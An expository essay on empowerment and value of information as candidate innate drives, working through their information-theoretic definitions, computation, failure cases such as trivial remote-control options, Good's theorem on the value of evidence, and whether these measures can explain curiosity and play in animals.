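# Empowerment and value of information as universal drives, and whether they explain play and curiosity

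## Drives, rewards and the claim to be tested

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Value of information measures how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses. Some researchers have proposed that animals and people seek both for their own sake, much as they seek food and warmth, and that this explains much of curiosity, play and fun.

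A kitten chases a leaf that it cannot eat and that poses no threat. A child breaks a toy by taking it apart to see what is inside. Both spend energy and run some risk without gaining food or safety, and neither needs an outside reward to do it. Something in them makes these activities rewarding, and the problem is to explain what it is and how it got there.

### A learning agent

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. The usual model of how agents learn comes from reinforcement learning, a field of computer science with roots in the study of animal learning. In the simplest version, the agent learns by trial and error. It tries an action, a built-in rule called the reward function scores the result, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A kitten's reward function presumably scores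 warm milk high and a scald low. The kitten is born with this scoring, which determines what it will learn to seek.

Reward often arrives late, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error which of the last hundred actions led to the milk. A second, learned score called the value function helps by estimating how much reward will follow from a situation. After enough mornings, the sound of the cupboard door predicts milk, and the kitten comes running when it hears the door. Much of the argument about play depends on the difference between reward and value. If a kitten likes chasing leaves, the liking may be part of its reward function, in which case it was there before the first leaf. Or it may be part of the value function, learned because earlier chases led to something the kitten already wanted. The kitten's behavior on any one afternoon would be the same in both cases.

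An agent can also learn a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. It can then plan by predicting where several courses of action would lead and choosing the best. The computation this takes grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With only two options at each step, there are 1,024 possible courses of action ten steps long and about a million twenty steps long. A practical agent therefore plans over a short horizon and uses its value function to estimate what lies beyond it.

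None of this settles how often an agent should try something new. Suppose a cat knows one hole in a barn wall where a mouse appears on one evening in three. There may be a better hole behind the shed. If the cat spends an evening at the old hole (exploitation), it learns nothing about the shed, but if it tries the shed (exploration), it may miss a mouse. A cat that only exploits could spend its life at a mediocre hole. The easy remedy is to act at random now and then, but random actions rarely reach a reward that requires many correct steps. An agent that picks left or right at random will make twenty correct choices in a row about once in a million attempts.

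Engineers often add a term to the reward function that rewards exploration itself. They call this intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology for motivation that comes from an activity itself, such as its novelty or the control it gives, and not from food, money or a score. Innate drives are not always intrinsic in this sense. Hunger is innate, but its reward comes from the food. In the 1950s some psychologists explained exploration by proposing drives to explore and to manipulate objects. Daniel Berlyne suggested in 1960 that animals look for a balance between the novel and the familiar.

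Saying that the kitten has a drive to explore mostly renames its behaviour. To explain the behaviour, we have to specify what the drive rewards and how much. Empowerment and value of information are attempts to specify this with a formula.

### A coin and a light switch

The formula for empowerment needs a unit of uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the usual one, the bit, which is the amount of information a device with two stable positions can store. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and the entropy of a coin toss X is its average surprise: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Each side of a fair coin has probability one half and carries one bit of surprise, so the entropy is one bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads carries only 0.15 bits and tails carries 3.32, but tails is rare, so the weighted average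 is 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because the outcome is certain.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose X is the position of a light switch, Y is the state of the lamp, and a person sets the switch by tossing a fair coin. If the wiring is sound, there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and knowing the switch position removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. If the wire is cut, the mutual information is zero. If a loose wire makes the lamp match the switch only nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The result also depends on how the person uses the switch. If they always leave it up, the lamp is always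 on, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is zero even though the switch works. Empowerment is meant to measure what an agent could do, so it takes the highest mutual information that any pattern of use would give.

### The proposal

Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, but no animal has descendants as its only reward and plans its life around that reward. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, explained why in an October 2022 essay, *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He estimated that humans take about 10¹¹ neural cycles to get from birth to reproduction, which is 32 years at 100 cycles a second, roughly the rate of the fastest synchronised brain waves. Even if the time were half as long, a brain that runs on 20 watts could not simulate that far ahead, and a newborn has hardly any world model to simulate with.

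Cannell argues that such a creature can pursue a nearer goal that almost always helps it reach the distant one. Whatever an animal will need in ten years, it will probably be better able to get it if it is alive, strong, well informed and free to move. In his view, evolution therefore produced brains that mostly seek control over the future, and the desires for power, knowledge and social status, along with curiosity and even fun, are parts or consequences of that pursuit. He calls learning driven by empowerment the primary driver of human intelligence. His main exception is sex, since an animal that sought only empowerment would never mate, and he adds the feelings of love and empathy that bind people to family and allies. The essay is mainly about AI. Cannell wanted to show that a safe AI could simply aim to empower people, and his account of brains is a premise of that argument.

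The idea predates the essay. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) argued that deaths carry too little information for evolution to shape a species' response to every situation, because a dead animal learns nothing and populations are finite and often small. This is a problem for the standard explanation of how animals explore a world where one mistake can kill, which is that evolution has biased each species toward the right behaviour in each situation. They conjectured that animals are also helped by a utility function, a rule for ranking situations, that is both local and universal. It is local because an animal can apply it without a long history or knowledge of the whole world, and universal because the same rule serves any species, adjusted to its body and niche. Such a rule would speed up evolution, because an animal would get some feedback from its present situation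 before its survival was decided.

Klyubin and colleagues gave the examples of the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. These measures are specific to each case, so sugar is no use as a general measure of how well a chimpanzee is doing. But more sugar, higher rank and more money all increase what their owner could do next. Klyubin and colleagues also cited the board game Othello, where play improved after players discovered that mobility, the number of moves open to them, is a rough guide to who has the better position. A companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, summarized the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

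An agent that follows the slogan is using a proxy objective, a quantity it pursues because the quantity usually goes with a goal that is too distant or too hard to compute. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the work that followed, give the everyday example of an animal that gets burned. It moves away because it feels pain, without reasoning about tissue damage or its chances of breeding. They also give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Nobody reaches this preference by comparing a whole life with the corkscrew to one without it. The preference seems to come from a general taste for being prepared. Such a taste is a far more ambitious proxy than pain, because it would have to cover nearly everything rather than one kind of trouble.

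Salge and colleagues also gave the conjecture its usual name and wording. According to the behavioural empowerment hypothesis, evolution has shaped animals and other organisms so that they "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". A hungry cat at a mouse hole has a specific goal, so the hypothesis does not apply to it until it has eaten. The words "as if" leave open what happens inside the animal. In a stronger version, the organism would actually compute its empowerment. Salge and colleagues decline to propose that version for biology because someone would first have to explain how an animal could do the computation.

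Cannell's position lies somewhere between the two versions, though exactly where is unclear. In the discussion under the essay, he agreed that empowerment is so complex that a brain can only approximate it, and described a hierarchy in which reproductive fitness leads to empowerment, and empowerment leads to curiosity, fun and the rest. That is compatible with evolution having installed curiosity directly. But he also thinks people come to use more direct, learned approximations of empowerment, because they grasp the usefulness of money so quickly. He also holds that a general signal of this kind drives most learning, which goes well beyond "as if".

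The claim includes a second quantity, value of information, because empowerment alone may not make an agent explore. Salge and colleagues say explicitly that they did not design empowerment to drive exploration. It ranks situations once an agent knows how its actions work, so by this measure an agent with high empowerment has no reason to look further, even if it knows little else about the world. Yet the kitten and the child both seem to be finding things out. Accordingly, in his exchange with Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, Cannell listed value of information alongside empowerment as a mostly innate motive.

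Byrnes gave the main opposing view in his reply to Cannell on 28 November 2022. He thinks that animals have many specific innate drives, and that no newborn could work out what will empower it.

### Three claims that can come apart

The proposal contains three claims, about definitions, usefulness and biology, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about definitions is that empowerment and value of information are exact quantities that someone could in principle calculate for a kitten as well as for a program in a maze. But "control over the future" is not exact until we specify what counts as a separate option, such as whether turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right are two options or one. If the answer depends on arbitrary choices about what to count, every prediction does too.

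The claim of usefulness is that an agent that pursues empowerment and value of information will usually end up better placed for whatever goal it turns out to have. This claim is about agents and environments in general, so it could be settled without studying animals. A quantity can easily be precise without being useful in this sense. For example, the number of pebbles within reach is precise, but pursuing it would help with hardly any goal.

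The biological claim is that animals and people actually pursue these quantities, and the usefulness of the quantities does not establish it. Reading serves nearly every goal a modern person might have, but nobody is born with a drive to read. Salge and colleagues concede that work on empowerment had not yet produced a conclusive argument for their hypotheses, but they suggest some ways to look for support. One can check whether an artificial agent that maximises empowerment behaves like an animal in a comparable situation, whether an animal's choices follow from their effect on its empowerment, or whether the situations people call preferable are the ones with high empowerment. These are reasonable tests of the "as if" version, but they would not show what the animal's reward function contains. A kitten born with a specific liking for small moving things would also chase the leaf, and might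 well gain empowerment by doing so.

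## How empowerment measures control over the future

Klyubin and colleagues treated the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. They counted two courses of action as different only if the agent could observe a difference in what followed. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as one option if the agent observes only the page, but as two if it also observes its hands. By this standard, an agent with a hundred possible actions has no control if the result always looks the same to it. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two situations, and can tell which one it is in, has two futures to choose from.

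For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, the formula is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum runs over every distribution p(a). A stands for a whole sequence of n actions, which the formula treats as a single choice. S′ is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. The calculation starts from a particular state s because the same actions have different effects in different places. I(A; S′ | s) is the mutual information between the sequence and the observation, and it depends on p(a), which is how often the agent would use each sequence. Taking the maximum removes this dependence and leaves a number that describes the agent's situation rather than its habits. Information theorists call the maximum the capacity of the channel.

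Mutual information alone cannot distinguish control from correlation. Suppose a cat goes indoors whenever clouds gather. Its movements then carry information about the rain, although it cannot affect the weather. Salge and colleagues therefore require the actions to be free interventions, as if the cat tossed a coin to decide whether to go in. The correlation with the rain then disappears, and the mutual information measures only what the cat causes.

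### Counting reachable states

The formula is much simpler in a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. Knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the observation, so H(S′|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S′). This entropy is highest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. Empowerment is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps.

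An agent on an endless square grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. Over two steps it has 25 possible action sequences, but many end in the same place, so it can reach only 13 cells: its own, the four next to it and the eight that are two steps away. Its two-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues give the formula for n steps on this grid as log₂(2n² + 2n + 1).

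The 13-cell example also shows why empowerment is defined as a maximum. If the agent picked one of its 25 sequences at random, the mutual information would be only 3.54 bits, because five sequences return it to its starting cell and only one takes it two cells north. To reach 3.70 bits, it would have to choose the sequences that lead to less likely cells more often, until all 13 cells were equally likely.

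In a corner, where walls block two of the four directions, the same agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is 2.58 bits. If the agent is dead, every sequence of actions has the same outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. Klyubin and colleagues suggested accounting for a predator by counting all sequences that end with the agent eaten as one outcome. Empowerment then falls near the predator without an added penalty for death.

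Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra bit means twice as many reachable states. Moving from the corner to the open grid more than doubles the number of reachable cells but adds only 1.12 bits. Going from one reachable state to two adds one bit, and so does going from a thousand to two thousand.

### Noise and feedback

Counting reachable states overstates an agent's control when its actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent can go left or right, but one time in ten it ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. It can still reach two places, so a count would give one bit, but the capacity is only 0.53 bits. The agent achieves this by choosing each side equally often. If it chose left 80 per cent of the time, the mutual information between its choice and where it ends up would be 0.36 bits. If the reversals happened half the time, the capacity would be zero. If they happened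 every time, it would return to one bit, because a control that always works backwards is as reliable as one that works normally.

An agent can have high empowerment without using the options that make it high, much as a person can have a large bank balance without spending it. On the open grid, the distribution of actions that reaches the maximum in the formula would send the agent to all 13 cells equally often. An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to do this. It calculates the empowerment of each place it could go next, moves to the best one and may well stay there. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the distribution in the formula is different from the one that governs the agent's behaviour.

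The definition so far assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without looking, which researchers call open-loop control. A kitten chasing a leaf changes course whenever the leaf does, which is closed-loop control. Reacting this way can give an agent much more control. Suppose two buttons send an agent left and right, but before each press a coin toss decides whether the buttons swap functions, and a light shows the result. The agent has one bit of control over where it goes if it checks the light before choosing a button, but zero bits if it commits to a button in advance.

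The survey by Salge and colleagues suggested that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, but Gregor and colleagues, in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), found one where it reversed the ranking of places. In their grid world, an agent that started in the middle and followed a fixed sequence of actions became more likely to trigger a reset as the sequence got longer. Open-loop calculations, which assume such fixed sequences, therefore gave the highest empowerment to a corridor in one corner. When the agent could react at each step, the middle had the highest empowerment, and its value grew with the square of the number of steps. That value must be the number of places the agent could reliably reach, since empowerment in bits can grow at most linearly with the number of steps. Gregor and colleagues concluded that nobody should use open-loop sequences even to measure empowerment.

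The closed-loop version replaces mutual information with directed information. At each step, it measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already revealed, then adds up these amounts. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits this extension to Capdepuy and adopts it because it is more general. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig also use it in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), and they count the whole path, whereas Klyubin and colleagues counted only its end. On the open grid, the 25 two-step sequences trace 25 different paths, so the agent has 4.64 bits of empowerment by this version and 3.70 by the original. Both figures are exact but measure different quantities, so an empowerment figure means little unless its author specifies the horizon,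 the sensor and whether different routes to the same end count separately.

### How to compute it

In a small world with noise, the standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which finds the best distribution over actions by repeated adjustment. Suppose an agent has three actions: left and right, which always work, and a jump that lands it on either side at random. The algorithm first gives each action a weight of one third. It then scores each action by how much its distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution. Left and right score one bit each, and the jump scores zero because its distribution matches the average. The algorithm multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of its score and rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives two fifths, two fifths and one fifth. The jump's weight shrinks each round, and the estimate of empowerment rises from 0.67 bits to 0.80,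 0.89 and 0.94, approaching 1.

The number of action sequences makes empowerment hard to calculate. The agent on the grid has 25 sequences two steps ahead, nearly 10 million ten steps ahead and about 95 trillion twenty steps ahead. At twenty steps, the sequences lead to only 841 cells, which gives an empowerment of 9.72 bits. On a deterministic grid, a program can avoid listing every sequence by marking the cells it reaches at each step, but in a noisy world the algorithm needs the full spread of outcomes for every sequence. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rules out the algorithm for a robot that has to calculate empowerment while operating, even for a single state at a time. For deterministic worlds, Salge, Glackin and Polani tried a method that needs less computation, sampling some of the sequences to see where they lead.

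Empowerment over a long horizon is not the sum of empowerment over shorter ones. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes two presses, each a 0 or a 1. Only at the end does the agent see a result, which is 1 if the presses differed and 0 if they matched. The first press has no visible effect, so its empowerment is zero. The second has a visible effect, but if the agent chose the first at random and no longer remembers it, knowing the second does not help predict the result. Together the two presses determine the result, so their joint empowerment is one bit. A kitten's value function, by contrast, adds up reward from one moment to the next. An agent could treat one-step empowerment as a reward and add it up too, but the total would not be its long-horizon empowerment.

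In large worlds, researchers settle for a lower bound on empowerment. The agent trains a second model to guess, from the situations before and after, which action the agent took. If the guesses are good, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. Belikov derives the bound as I(A; S′ | s) ≥ E[log q(a|s′, s) − log π(a|s)], where E is an average over what happens, q is the probability the second model gives to the action the agent took, and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. For the left-right choice that goes wrong one time in ten, a model that gives 90 per cent to the likelier action recovers the full 0.53 bits, while one that gives it 70 per cent recovers only 0.36. The bound can therefore be low because the agent has little control, because the second model is poor or because the agent is not choosing its actions in the best proportions, and these causes can't be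 distinguished from the bound alone.

If an arm could stop at any point along a line and a perfect sensor could tell all the points apart, its empowerment would be infinite. Researchers avoid this by assuming that the sensor has some noise and that the strength of the actions is limited. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the world near the agent's current path. This case has a known solution called water-filling, which divides a limited amount of effort among independent directions of control and favours those where effort has the most effect.

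### Agents that already knew their world

The early demonstrations avoided most of these difficulties. Their worlds were small and mostly deterministic, and the agent, or the program that did the calculation, had an exact model of what every action would do.

Klyubin and colleagues began with a box on the open grid. In five steps, an agent far from the box can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. If the box is fixed, it blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now bring about about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. The formula was the same in both cases, and nothing in it referred to boxes. But when they left the pushable box out of what the agent could sense, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the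 agent could still push the box as easily as before.

They also mapped a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of ten steps, empowerment ranged from 4.50 bits in the most isolated cells to 6.41 bits in the best connected, or from about 23 reachable cells to 85. Cells with high empowerment mostly had short average distances to the rest of the maze. This is encouraging, since a central position is useful to an agent that does not yet know where it will have to go. But the result is modest, because in a deterministic maze, counting the cells within ten steps is bound to roughly measure centrality.

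Salge, Glackin and Polani let agents use calculated empowerment to decide how to rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks modelled on the game *Minecraft*. Agents with different bodies built recognisably different structures, each suited to what that body could do. When the researchers added hazards, the agent first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible to itself. It considered only a random sample of its possible action sequences, so different runs produced different solutions to the same problem. The researchers call these results simple and exploratory, but the results show that an agent can do useful construction work without a plan or a reward for building if it starts with a correct model of its world. The task is harder for agents that have to learn the model.

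### Variety without control

An agent has empowerment only if its actions affect which future occurs, so having many possible futures is not enough. For example, suppose a slot machine has three reels of ten symbols and a row of ten identical levers. Whichever lever the player pulls, each of the 1,000 combinations is equally likely, so the result has an entropy of nearly 10 bits. But the choice of lever has no effect on the result, so the player's empowerment over the reels is zero. A player who may also leave the machine alone has about one bit of empowerment, because they can decide whether the reels spin. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability, which matches the two terms of the formula. H(S′) is high when many outcomes are possible, and subtracting H(S′|A) removes the part the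 agent cannot control.

In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues propose a different drive. Their agent tries to follow as many different paths of actions and states as it can over the rest of its life. At each step it receives a reward of α H(A|s) + β H(S′|s, a), with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor. The first term rewards the agent for varying its actions, and the second rewards it for going where the results of an action are hard to predict. If β is zero, only the variety of actions counts. If β is positive, noise increases the reward, whereas noise always reduces empowerment. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative β would approximate empowerment.

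They tested the difference with a noisy room, where the agent jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. An agent there has no empowerment over a single step. Occupancy agents with a positive β were drawn to the room, and more strongly as β grew. Those that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, since an agent that cannot control its movements cannot count on reaching food.

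Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then compared occupancy and empowerment agents in two tests. In the first, each agent lived in four connected rooms with food in a corner of each, used energy at every step and died when its energy ran out. The occupancy agent built up its reserves, travelled through all four rooms and, unless the food was very meagre, visited every spot. The empowerment agent, with a five-step horizon, stood in the middle of a room and repeatedly went to the food when its energy was low, then came back. In the second test, each agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the trial ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The empowerment agent, now with a three-step horizon, held the pole almost upright, because small pushes make the most difference there. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers describe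 as dancing.

The comparison was uneven because the occupancy agent took its whole discounted future into account, while the empowerment agent looked only three or five steps ahead and always moved to the best nearby state. The occupancy agent was also rewarded for varied behaviour, so its variety is unsurprising. Still, the empowerment agent's dull behaviour follows from the definition of empowerment, and better engineering would not remove it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that calculating the agent's empowerment more precisely made it even more predictable. An agent that values only what it could do has no reason to do it, so it stays wherever its options are best. Empowerment alone therefore has trouble explaining the play of a kitten, which does not simply stay where it has the best options.

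### Echoes, remote controls and passwords

Empowerment measures how much information an agent can put into its own later observations, so anything that faithfully returns what the agent does will score well. A mirror helps an agent that cannot otherwise sense its own posture, because each pose becomes a distinguishable outcome, but it adds nothing for an agent that already feels where its limbs are. An echo is a more serious problem. Belikov describes two agents that take turns sending messages, where one simply repeats whatever it receives. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the sender gets 4.70 bits from each one-letter message, the highest value possible. A partner with something of its own to say would give the sender less, because its replies would be harder to predict from the message. A notebook raises the same problem, and Belikov expects that an agent with one could learn to fill it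 with random symbols.

A remote control with 100 reliable channels gives its owner 100 distinguishable outcomes at the press of a button, which is 6.64 bits of empowerment. A free agent on the open grid has only 5.93 bits five steps ahead. A prisoner in a cell just large enough to stand in, with a television and this remote control, would therefore have more empowerment than the free agent. At seven steps, the free agent can reach 113 cells, or 6.82 bits, while the prisoner still has 6.64. But more channels would put the prisoner ahead again, and at any fixed horizon, enough trivial options would do the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that a device that gives a person unlimited influence over things irrelevant to all their possible goals can score higher than one that lets them achieve every one of those goals. The measure of power they compare with empowerment starts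 from a list of goals.

A designer could leave the television screen out of what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this kind of choice explicit by using a matrix to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. With the screen left out, the remote control adds nothing to the agent's empowerment, but only because someone decided beforehand that channels do not matter. For an animal, that decision would have to come from its senses or from evolution. The measure is still well defined, but the choice of sensor, rather than the formula, now provides part of the explanation of what the animal seeks.

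Belikov looks for a remedy in the environment. If every action uses energy and a tired agent loses control of its movements, its empowerment falls as it tires, and it eventually has to leave the television to eat. He thinks agents probably cannot solve the problem by themselves. He also thinks that it affects every reward based on information and that people have it too, as some show with video games. Hunger would limit how long the agent spends with the remote control, but it would not stop the agent from coming back after every meal.

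Another fault is that empowerment, when computed from a correct and complete model of the world, includes outcomes that an agent doesn't know how to bring about. For example, anyone with a keyboard could type the password to a stranger's bank account. Typing it would open the account for a thief just as it would for the owner, so the money counts as equally within reach of both. But the thief doesn't know the password, and nobody would say that he controls the account.

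Empowerment calculated from the true state of the world can overstate the control of an agent that doesn't know that state. Suppose a safe has a dial with eight settings, one of which opens it, and the agent gets one try. Given the true state of the safe, the agent can bring about two outcomes, open and closed, so its empowerment is one bit. But an agent that doesn't know the combination has a one-in-eight chance whichever setting it picks, so its choice carries no information about the outcome. Salge and colleagues account for this with contextual empowerment, which is calculated from what the agent can tell about its situation and averages over what it can't. By this measure, the agent has zero bits without the combination and one bit with it. In general, an agent with partial knowledge of the present state has at least as much empowerment as one with no knowledge, and at most as much as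 one with complete knowledge.

The horizon matters here too. If the ignorant agent has eight turns at the dial and the safe stays open once it opens, the agent can try every setting and get its full bit of empowerment without learning anything first. That won't work on the bank account, because a standard keyboard allows about 6.6 quadrillion eight-character passwords, and trying them all at one per second would take some 200 million years.

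The contextual version gives the sensible answer in both cases, but it measures the control the agent believes it has. An agent that is certain of a wrong combination would also compute one bit, and would not discover its mistake until it tried the safe. An agent that finds the right combination on a slip of paper goes from zero bits to one, although neither the safe nor anything else it could act on has changed.

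## What a piece of information is worth

The slip of paper with the safe's combination is worth a lot if the safe holds gold and nothing if the safe is empty, although it adds one bit of control either way. Value of information, the second quantity in Cannell's proposal, measures that worth. Ronald Howard, an engineer and a founder of decision analysis, defined it in *Information Value Theory* (1966) as how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before making its best choice than if it makes its best choice now.

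### A forager's choice

Suppose a forager has time for one trip. It can go to a bush that it knows has food worth 5, or to a patch that has food worth 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The patch is worth 4 on average, so if the forager has to choose now, it goes to the bush and gets 5. If it can first find out whether the patch has food, it will go there if it does and to the bush otherwise. It then expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is 2 more than it gets by choosing now, so the information is worth 2. The forager should be willing to give up anything less than 2 to get it.

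Information is worth something only if one of the possible findings would change the choice. Finding out about the patch removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If a good patch yielded only 4, finding out would remove just as much uncertainty, but the forager would go to the bush whatever it learned, so the information would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the bush were bare, because the forager would go to the patch either way.

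Weak evidence can be worth a lot or nothing, depending on whether it can lead to a better choice. Suppose the forager can smell the patch from a distance, and the smell is right 80 per cent of the time. A promising smell raises the chance of a good patch from 40 to 73 per cent, which makes the patch better than the bush. A forager that goes to the patch only when the smell is promising expects 6, compared with 5 from the bush. The smell is therefore worth 1, half as much as certainty, although it carries only 0.27 bits. If the smell is right only 60 per cent of the time, a promising one raises the chance of a good patch to 50 per cent. The patch is then worth 5, no more than the bush, so the smell is worth nothing even though it still carries a little information about the patch.

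### Why free information does no harm on average

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal chooser, where utility measures how much the chooser values a result. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

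The forager's choice is enough to show how the proof works. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of getting it.

| | Bush | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch is good (0.4) | 2 | 4 |
| Patch is bad (0.6) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

A forager that chooses now has to pick one column for both rows, so it can get at most 5, the larger column total. A forager that learns first can pick the better entry in each row, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. Picking row by row can never do worse, because the forager could always pick the same column in every row. This holds for a table of any size, and the two results are equal only when one column is at least as good as the others in every row.

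The theorem is about average results, so true information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they plan to stay in. Then they learn from an accurate report that it isn't raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, find that it is windy and get 6 instead of 8. They were still right to want a report on whether it was raining, because beforehand they could expect 9.3 with it and 8 without it.

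Good's proof also relies on several conditions, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation has to be free, and it must not change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The chooser must also be certain of reasoning well afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to give him a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would do better to skip the experiment.

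A less obvious condition is that the possible findings must not overlap. Pettigrew describes a case that works like a blurred dial with four positions, where a person can rule out only the position opposite the true one. If the dial is at 1, they rule out 3 and are left with 4, 1 and 2. Two of these three are even, so a bet on "even" that wins 4 or loses 6 looks favourable, and they take it and lose. The same thing happens at every position, so someone who looks at the dial always loses 6. Someone who doesn't look would refuse the bet and lose nothing. A more reflective person would work out that the dial is at 1, because only that position lets them rule out 3, but few animals are likely to reason this way about their own eyesight.

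Knowledge can also spoil one of the options. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography after learning who the novel's villain is. The paper treats refusing to read the plot summary as rational, because the pleasure of the novel depends on not yet knowing the villain.

The theorem holds whatever the chooser wants, which is a good reason to think that knowledge is useful to agents of every kind. But it shows only that free information is worth at least zero. Its actual value depends on the chooser's goals and future choices. Information is also rarely free for an animal, since going to look takes time and energy and may attract a predator.

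### A lifetime of choices

Usually the forager can find out about the patch only by going there. If it has only one trip, going there is a mistake, because it gives up 5 for an average of 4 and can't use what it learns. But suppose the patch stays good or bad from day to day, and the forager has two days. If it tries the patch on the first day, it expects 4 that day and 7 the next, for a total of 11, compared with 10 from two trips to the bush. Over ten days the totals are 67 and 50. Trying the patch is therefore worthwhile early in life but not on the last day.

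To value information correctly, an agent has to consider everything it might later do with it. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) treat the agent's entire history of actions, observations and rewards as part of its present situation, so the best plan has to account for how each action would change what the agent knows. Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten there is something better on a neighbouring bush. Crossing to the bush uses energy and delays a meal. A caterpillar that cares mostly about its next meal should eat where it is, but one that gives enough weight to the future should go and look, since it can stay if it finds food there and otherwise return to the weed for good.

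Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what an ideal agent could expect from its present position if it still had its original beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's history changes that expectation. Under this definition, bad news can have negative value. A caterpillar that discovers the bush is bare expects less than before, even though knowing this will save it further trips. To decide whether to look, it has to average over what it might find.

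Nobody could calculate the value of information exactly over a whole life. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step has four possible histories after one step and about a trillion after twenty, and an animal's life has far more than twenty steps. The agent would need to know the best action after every history and have a probability for every kind of world it might be living in. So if value of information is an innate motive, as Cannell proposes, the brain must use a simpler signal as a proxy.

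### Four simpler signals

Information gain is the closest of these signals to the original, but it measures only the reduction in uncertainty and leaves out the payoff. Lindley (1956) introduced it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. If W is the unknown and y is the observation, the gain is H(W) − H(W | y), and its average over all possible observations is the mutual information between the two. The forager's patch scores 0.97 bits whatever the food there is worth. A surprising observation can make the gain negative by leaving an agent less certain than it was. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewards its simulated agents for how far an observation moves their estimated probabilities, in either direction.

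Novelty is easier to compute because the agent only has to count how often it has encountered each situation. The reward for reaching a situation falls as its count rises. A prediction-error reward is proportional to how surprising an outcome is, measured in bits. A learning-progress reward depends on how fast the agent's prediction error is falling.

Two coins show how these signals differ. The first has the same face on both sides, but the agent doesn't know which face. The second is fair, and the agent knows it. The first toss of the double-faced coin gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information gain, and later tosses give neither. Learning progress is high as the agent goes from guessing to certainty, then drops to zero. The fair coin gives one bit of surprise on every toss, but no information gain or learning progress. Novelty wears off at the same rate for both coins, whether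 or not there is anything to learn.

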